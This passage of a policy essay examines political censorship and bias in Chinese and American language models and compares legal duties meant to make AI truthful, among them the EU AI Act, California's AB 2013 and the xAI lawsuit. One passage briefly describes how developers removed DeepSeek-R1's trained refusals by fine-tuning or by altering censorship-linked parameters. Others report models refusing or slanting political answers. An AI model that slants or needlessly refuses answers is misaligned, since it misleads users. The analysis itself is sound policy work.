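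*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of mostly Western models, but those of a version hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive American topics. These results seem to suggest that the slant came from DeepSeek's service, but other researchers have also found it inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that is linked to agreement with the Chinese government. Amazon may have used different settings or instructions, which would be enough to change the answers even with the same weights.

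The effects of pre-training are harder to separate from those of fine-tuning, because both change the same weights. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) offers a clue. It examined the internal workings of several models and found that all of them recognised the same politically sensitive content but handled it very differently. In answers to 32 Chinese-language questions, Qwen used the Communist Party's framing 94% of the time and DeepSeek 78%, whereas GLM, another Chinese model, was mostly accurate.

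A model can't recognise a subject that its developer removed completely from the training data, so the result suggests that fine-tuning is the main cause of these differences. But a model can recognise the name of an event without having learned much about it, so filtered data may also contribute. The claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist looks more like missing knowledge than a trained refusal.

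Pan and Xu found further evidence that Chinese web text is not the main cause of refusals. If it were, asking in English should remove most of them. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

### Open weights outside China

Once a company has released a model's weights, developers in other countries can retrain it and run it without the company's filter. This matters because many products are built on Chinese models. Colville and colleagues report that Qwen was the starting point for 39% of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025.

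Refusals are fairly easy to remove. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two ways developers have done this with DeepSeek-R1. Some fine-tuned it on factual answers to the questions it had refused. Others found the parameters most closely associated with censorship and altered or removed them. Both groups reported that their models answered political questions and kept most of their general ability.

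A slant in a model's answers is harder to remove than a refusal, partly because it is harder to notice. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 with support from Japan's economy ministry. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside China's denials. In one answer it described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud and said it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. It stated that Japan occupies the disputed islands in the East China Sea when the prompt used only their Japanese name, but called them Chinese territory when the prompt added the Chinese name. The researchers asked each question only three times, which is too few to measure how often the model gives such answers.

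Developers can also train a second model on a Chinese model's answers, which is called distillation. The San Francisco company CTGT distilled a model for financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that wasn't. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

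The two cases are compatible. Abeja started with Qwen's weights, which contained whatever Alibaba had trained into them. A distilled model learns from the answers its developer selects, and answers about option pricing include little about political topics such as Xinjiang. CTGT tested only one pair of models and couldn't say why the censorship had not carried over. A developer who distilled a general chatbot from thousands of political answers might well get a different result.

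### Law, company, language and market

A Chinese company that trains a model for Chinese users has several reasons to produce answers the government likes. The law requires it, the Chinese web contains a lot of official text, and domestic customers may want such answers or at least not object to them. Managers may also go further than the law demands, or agree with the government. These factors would all shift the answers the same way, so comparing Chinese and American models can't separate their effects. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

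Qwen and GLM come from companies under the same law, and both received their questions in Chinese, yet one mostly repeated the party's framing and the other mostly didn't. So at least some of the difference must come from the companies' own decisions.

The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the Chinese models released later. The law might explain the difference, but Pan and Xu note that the model's academic origins could too. GLM, from the same developer, was still fairly accurate in 2026, after years under the Measures. This favours the second explanation, though 32 questions are too few to settle it.

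Buyl and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026). They had models from several countries describe well-known political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Favourability varied with the developer's region and the language of the prompt. American models also differed from each other over progressive values, and Chinese models made for the domestic market differed from those made for international users. The same law applies to the developers of both kinds of Chinese model, so the intended market seems to matter as well.

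There is some direct evidence that Chinese regulators change what companies do. According to an official report that Pan and Xu quote, during the 2025 campaign BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate dates from 2023, so the campaign can't have caused it.

A country's laws may affect models that they don't cover. In tests run from Australia, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gave ten commercial models identical political prompts about ten countries. Five of those countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, restrict political speech. According to Fortune (2026), American models sometimes behaved as if those restrictions applied to users elsewhere, which the Board calls "censorship-by-proxy". Thai law doesn't require an American company's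 model to refuse when a user in Sydney asks it to criticize Thailand. The models may have learned from web text that such criticism is dangerous, or their developers may have trained them to be cautious about it everywhere.

### American models after the 2025 order

The US order calls for neutrality, so if it worked, models would lean less in either direction. If a model leaned left, a shift to the right would count as success only until the lean was gone. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues that the White House is pressing companies towards conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality". Tests of the models don't clearly show a shift towards either neutrality or conservative beliefs.

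The Washington Post tested several models in June 2026, almost a year after the order. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

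The newspaper took its questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth survey of older models, which had also placed OpenAI and Gemini at opposite ends. The two tests can't show whether the slant grew or shrank, because members of the public rated longer answers in the survey, while a reporter classified answers of at most 30 words for the newspaper. That limit may also push a model to choose a side. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results.

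*PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played conversations on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some models have changed. Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026), an opinion article, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 readily answered two political quizzes that a newer Claude model avoided, and that Grok's answers moved closer to Elon Musk's beliefs over time. It adds that the Pentagon did not try to push Grok towards neutrality as a condition of purchase. If that is right, Grok's change is more likely due to its owner than to the purchasing rules.

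OpenAI's report that its GPT-5 models were less biased than their predecessors is also weak evidence that the order had an effect. The company released GPT-5 about two weeks after Trump signed the order, which left almost no time for retraining. Federal contracts did not have to include the two principles until December 2025, so any effect of the purchasing terms would be recent. It might also not show up in public tests, since a vendor can sell agencies a version with different instructions.

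Even a large measured change could result from using a different test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions, and their answers agreed most with those of left-wing politicians. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, and their votes most often matched the positions of centrist parties. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks more like a bias towards the status quo than a political leaning. A researcher who used the questionnaire before the order and the referendums after it would find a move to the centre even if the models had not changed.

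### When the judge of objectivity has a stake

A duty to make training data objective can make the data less accurate if the authority enforcing the duty has a stake in how events are described. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages about the killings in Beijing in June 1989, of which 900 are accurate and 100 repeat the official account. If a provider filters out the 900 as harmful to the national image, the share of pages acceptable to the authority rises from 10% to 100%, while the share of accurate pages falls from 90% to zero.

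A model can learto treat faithfulness to a government's position as accuracy. In written reasoning about Taiwan quoted in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek R1 wrote that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle".

The damage is limited to subjects in which the authority has a stake. The Chinese government has no reason to misstate the boiling point of ethanol, and the gap between Chinese and other models shrinks on less sensitive questions. But users can't easily tell which subjects are affected, as the question about the Great Wall shows.

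American evaluators can have a stake too. CAISI decides which Chinese narratives count as inaccurate, and its announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". Its finding is still credible because Pan and Xu found a similar gap with different questions and published their data. The finding would be much weaker if only CAISI could run such a test.

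Defenders of regulation can reply that an unregulated corpus isn't neutral either. In the Washington Post's test, DeepSeek's model leaned left on American politics almost as much as OpenAI's, and both argued against the death penalty. China carries out executions and most Americans support the death penalty, so neither Chinese law nor American public opinion explains this answer. Plausible causes include a slant in the web text both companies use and fine-tuning on similar examples.

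Training on unfiltered text can also carry a foreign government's censorship into a model. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model from Latvia, filter Russian-language text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on them mostly reflect a single state-endorsed view. The project cites a list of Russian state-controlled sites that Latvia's media regulator has blocked, but Latvia is not a neutral party in a dispute with Russia.

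The people who filtered TildeOpen's training data had a stake in the answer when they judged what was true, much as a Chinese provider does. The main difference is how many models the judgement affects. Another developer can keep the Russian pages, and users can compare the two models. China's rules apply to every chatbot offered to the public there, so when the authority is wrong about a subject, a user who switches to another approved chatbot will probably find the same error.

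## Would duties on outputs, process or disclosure work better?

Instead of regulating training data, a legislator who wants truthful AI could set standards for a model's answers, prescribe how developers check their work, or require them to publish what they trained on. For a general chatbot, a duty on outputs comes closest to the goal, but someone then has to rule on individual answers. A strict duty on data suits systems with a narrow task and a small set of training data.

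### Falsehoods that a model could have avoided

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging AI systems by their "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. The judgement depends on what information the system had, how well contemporary AI understands the subject, and how much certainty the subject calls for. It doesn't depend on why the system made the statement or whether it harmed anyone, because tracing harm is expensive and some victims never notice the deception.

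The standard concerns whether a system's statements are true. An honesty standard would instead require the system to say only what it believes, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs, and a developer who profits from a false claim could comply by training the model to believe it.

A chatbot that invents a birthday for an obscure person would break this standard if current models can detect when they are guessing. The proof that calibrated base models must hallucinate doesn't rule out compliance, because the chatbot could answer "I don't know". If it repeats a town's own incorrect population figure, nobody deserves a penalty, because the town was a reasonable source to trust.

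Later experiments suggest how a regulator could measure negligence. A consistency check that any developer could run removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA, so most of those errors were arguably negligent. As better checks appear, more of the remaining errors would count as negligent. The Hangzhou court that dismissed the claim over a false answer used a weaker test, comparing the provider with common industry practice.

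Even evaluators cannot answer some questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment. On these questions, Evans and colleagues would penalise only overconfidence. A model could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. This approach protects unpopular views that may later prove right. It also gives developers an incentive to attach caveats to everything, although users would probably find that irritating and choose another chatbot.

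### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) target a wider problem they call "careless speech". A model produces careless speech when it answers a factual question in a way that an average user would take as true, but the answer has a fault such as a factual error, missing context, reliance on a single school of thought, no sign of uncertainty, or missing or invented references. One such answer does little damage, but millions could gradually erode shared knowledge.

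An answer about the causes of a war could contain only true sentences but rely entirely on historians from one side. It would contain no negligent falsehood, but it would be careless speech under the wider definition. Evans and colleagues hope that users would expose the slant with follow-up questions.

The wider definition covers more real faults but is much harder to apply. Read literally, it includes a correct statement that ethanol boils at about 78 °C if the chatbot gives no reference. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless, which is a serious problem for any rule that carries penalties.

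They propose a new duty because they found that EU law requires truth only in particular sectors, professions and state institutions. The AI Act does not require general-purpose models to give true answers. The Digital Services Act mostly covers platforms that host other people's content, and the revised product liability rules compensate for damage such as injury or lost data. They also judged that a proposed directive on AI liability was unlikely to help, and the European Commission has since withdrawn it.

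In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Google's autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed a businessman's name. Neither suggestion had any basis in fact. The court held that the suggestions infringed his rights, even though they only reflected what other users had searched for, because people expect them to have some real connection with the name. Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but it had to act once someone told it about a violation and prevent similar ones afterwards.

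The same rule could help Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, but it wouldn't help a user who receives an outdated population figure, because that error harms nobody's reputation.

Wachter and colleagues propose a duty that goes well beyond acting on complaints. Providers would have to align their models with "ground truth", draw on varied and representative sources, report how they did so, and consult local people about contentious subjects. In practice, according to the University of Oxford (2024), this would include being open about training data and fine-tuning, and building fact-checking and confidence scores into answers.

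Confidence scores are the easiest part to enforce. A regulator could ask a chatbot a few thousand factual questions and check whether the answers it marks as 90% certain are right about 90% of the time. No comparable test shows whether its sources on the status of Taiwan are representative, and the local people to consult would differ between Taipei and Beijing.

### Who would rule on the answers

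Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of institution. A certifier tests a system before release and needs full access to it, as well as some guarantee that the company deploys the version it submitted. An adjudicator rules on statements that people report after release and needs a record of each statement and its context. Only an adjudicator is likely to deal with an error like the one about Holmen.

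Either institution could fall under political control. A government might appoint sympathetic judges to rule on one disputed subject. Later judges might follow their rulings, or rely on AI systems those judges had approved, so the original bias could last for decades. Evans and colleagues suggest basing decisions on evidence instead of precedent and spreading the work across several bodies or a decentralised community like Wikipedia's. Having several bodies makes it harder for one group to control them all, but more likely that at least one is captured.

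They also consider it a warning sign when a rule bans an opinion no matter how carefully the model qualifies it. China's rules already seem to have this effect on accounts of the killings in Beijing in June 1989.

Wachter and colleagues also insist that no public or private body should be the sole arbiter of truth. But if a provider can be fined, a regulator or court must eventually decide whether it broke the rule, even after wide consultation. In the United States, a general truth duty would also face the free-speech objections that critics have raised against the FTC's proposal. A body that can only require a model to express doubt is much less dangerous than one that can dictate the model's answer.

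### What training-data summaries reveal

Disclosure rules largely avoid the problem of the judge, because the state doesn't have to decide what is true. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The Commission's template, from July 2025, asks for:

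- the approximate amount of each type of data
- the main public data sets, and whether the provider used licensed data, users' data or synthetic data
- the web domains that supplied the most text (the top 10%, with a shorter list for small companies)
- measures to respect copyright and remove illegal content

It has no question about accuracy.

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI available to Californians, including free services and systems released as far back as 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what developers must cover in the law's 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data sets, the number of data points, the presence of copyrighted or personal material, the collection dates, any use of synthetic data, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data. The law sets no penalty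 of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

The published summaries are broad. OpenAI's and Anthropic's EU summaries list types of sources but not their proportions. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California disclosure groups the data for all its systems into categories such as public material, partners' data and users' data, and gives the start of collection as around 2018.

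A reader could hardly detect slant or error from this summary. A thousand web pages about one historical event contain roughly a million tokens, which is a ten-millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus. A developer could delete every accurate page about the event without changing any figure in the summary. AB 2013 does require the developer to say why it cleaned the data, but "to improve quality" would be a truthful answer for almost any filter.

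A list of domains is more useful because a reader might recognise a site known for invented news, but it would still miss a lot of copied material, such as the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found mostly outside known government and news sites.

Collection dates help most with accuracy, because users can see from them which events are too recent for the training data to cover. The dates don't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

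### xAI's challenge to the California law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California just before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's argument that training data sets are trade secrets, valuable because competitors can't see them. xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, and that it is too vague.

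On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the state may regulate more freely than other speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

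xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the law makes companies state facts that help consumers choose between models (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that bring accurate product information to the public.

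The court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page on the case by the campaign group CAIDP, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply.

At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question exposes a weakness in the state's position, because California defends the summaries partly as too high-level to reveal secrets, but a summary that vague does little to help a consumer compare two models. xAI has a similar problem. It says that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals, yet Popular AI finds that xAI's published disclosure names only broad groups, such as public internet data.

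Developers can't always disclose more detail about their training data. Another California bill, AB 412, would require them to identify the copyrighted works in it. The bill stalled in 2025. Mullin (2025) welcomed this in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* because he thought the bill threatened small developers. Lawmakers took it up again in 2026. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the information often doesn't exist. Many web pages name no author, let alone the owner of each photograph. A duty to list every false statement in a corpus would be even harder to meet, since the developer would first have to find them all.

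### Duties on the process

A process duty requires a developer to take particular steps and show that it took them. For truthfulness, the useful steps would be to document how it chose its sources, audit a sample of the training data for errors that matter to the system's purpose, publish the error rate, and give people a way to report false answers. A careful developer can do all of this even though errors will remain, and an inspector can check each step.

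Companies can also comply on paper without improving anything, as they can with China's "truthfulness assessment". Requiring them to publish an error rate is stronger, but if developers audit themselves, it discourages thorough checking, because the company that checks most thoroughly will find the most errors and look worst. An outside auditor would therefore have to draw the samples and apply the same definition of an error to every company.

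Reporting the accuracy of a general corpus requires at least two figures: the share of checkable statements that are false and the share of text that nobody can check. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the chatbot, which may produce unsupported answers to questions its training data doesn't cover.

A channel for users to report errors corrects faults that audits miss. The regulator could require a company to publish how many complaints it received, how long it took to respond, and how often the same falsehood reappeared when someone repeated the question a few hundred times. The channel depends on users recognising errors, and people who would usually notice a false story about themselves may not notice a wrong drug dose.

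### Where a strict data duty works

Suppose a hospital group wants an AI assistant that answers doctors' questions from 200 clinical guidelines chosen by its medical board. The guidelines contain 8,000 recommendations. If two clinicians each check every recommendation against the current published edition, at five minutes per check, the work takes about 1,300 hours, or two thirds of a person-year.

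A result standard is reasonable here. The law could require every entry to match the current edition, and an inspector could prove a breach by finding a wrong dose. When a medical society changes a recommendation, staff can replace that entry the same day. If two societies recommend different blood-pressure targets, the library can list both targets and name the society behind each, or the board can choose one and tell the doctors.

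"Accurate" here means faithful to a named source. The guideline may be wrong, but the society that issued it is responsible for that and already has procedures for reviewing the evidence.

The duty would have to name the library expressly. Guidelines that the assistant only looks up when it answers are not training data under the AI Act, because they weren't used to adjust the model's parameters. The underlying language model will still have learned from a web crawl, and it may misread a guideline or answer from what it learned there, so the developer also needs to test the output. If the assistant makes no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen questions of the kind doctors ask, its true error rate on such questions is very probably below 0.3%.

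Wachter and colleagues point out that this kind of medical assistant falls between medical websites and medical professionals, both of which the law already regulates to some extent. A duty to keep the library correct would fill part of that gap.

None of this applies to a general chatbot as a whole. No board could approve a set of texts that covers short stories, town populations and the causes of wars, and 1,000 correct answers about medicine would reveal little about how accurately the chatbot answers questions about history. But its developer could add a checked medical library and have the chatbot consult it for every question about a drug dose. A strict data duty could then apply to that library but not to the web crawl.

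### How the options compare

| Duty | Can anyone measure compliance? | Who judges truth? | Cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True data, general chatbot | Only as an estimated error rate | Whoever checks the sample | Prohibitive if strict |
| True data, narrow system | Yes, entry by entry | The issuer of the reference text | Moderate |
| No negligent falsehoods | Fairly well for settled facts | A certifier, adjudicator or court | High, with a risk of penalties |
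| No careless speech | Partly, for example through confidence scores | The provider after consultation, then a regulator or court | High |
| Documented process | Yes, but good records can hide poor checks | The developer's checkers and an auditor | Moderate to high |
| Public summary | Easy to see if it exists, hard to see if it is complete | Nobody | Low |

Audits burden small companies proportionally more because they take about the same amount of work whatever the size of the corpus. The three person-years needed to fact-check a sample of 4,000 documents are trivial for OpenAI but half the annual working time of a six-person firm. Checking 400 documents would take about a third of a person-year. If that smaller sample put the share of faulty documents at 4%, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, which is precise enough to identify a very bad corpus.

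Most small firms fine-tune a model that someone else trained. AB 2013 has no size threshold and can cover these firms, because fine-tuning may count as a substantial modification. But the law, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), refers to data "used by the developer", so a firm can plausibly describe only its own data. A duty on outputs is harder to divide this way, because a user who gets a false answer can't tell whether the error came from the small firm's 3,000 examples or from the original model.

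Evans and colleagues warn that rules that are expensive to follow and easy to evade burden legitimate companies more than unscrupulous ones. They suggest letting private certifiers compete to test systems against a government standard, which might lower the cost of compliance. But certifiers could also win customers by being lenient, so the government would have to retest some certified systems itself.
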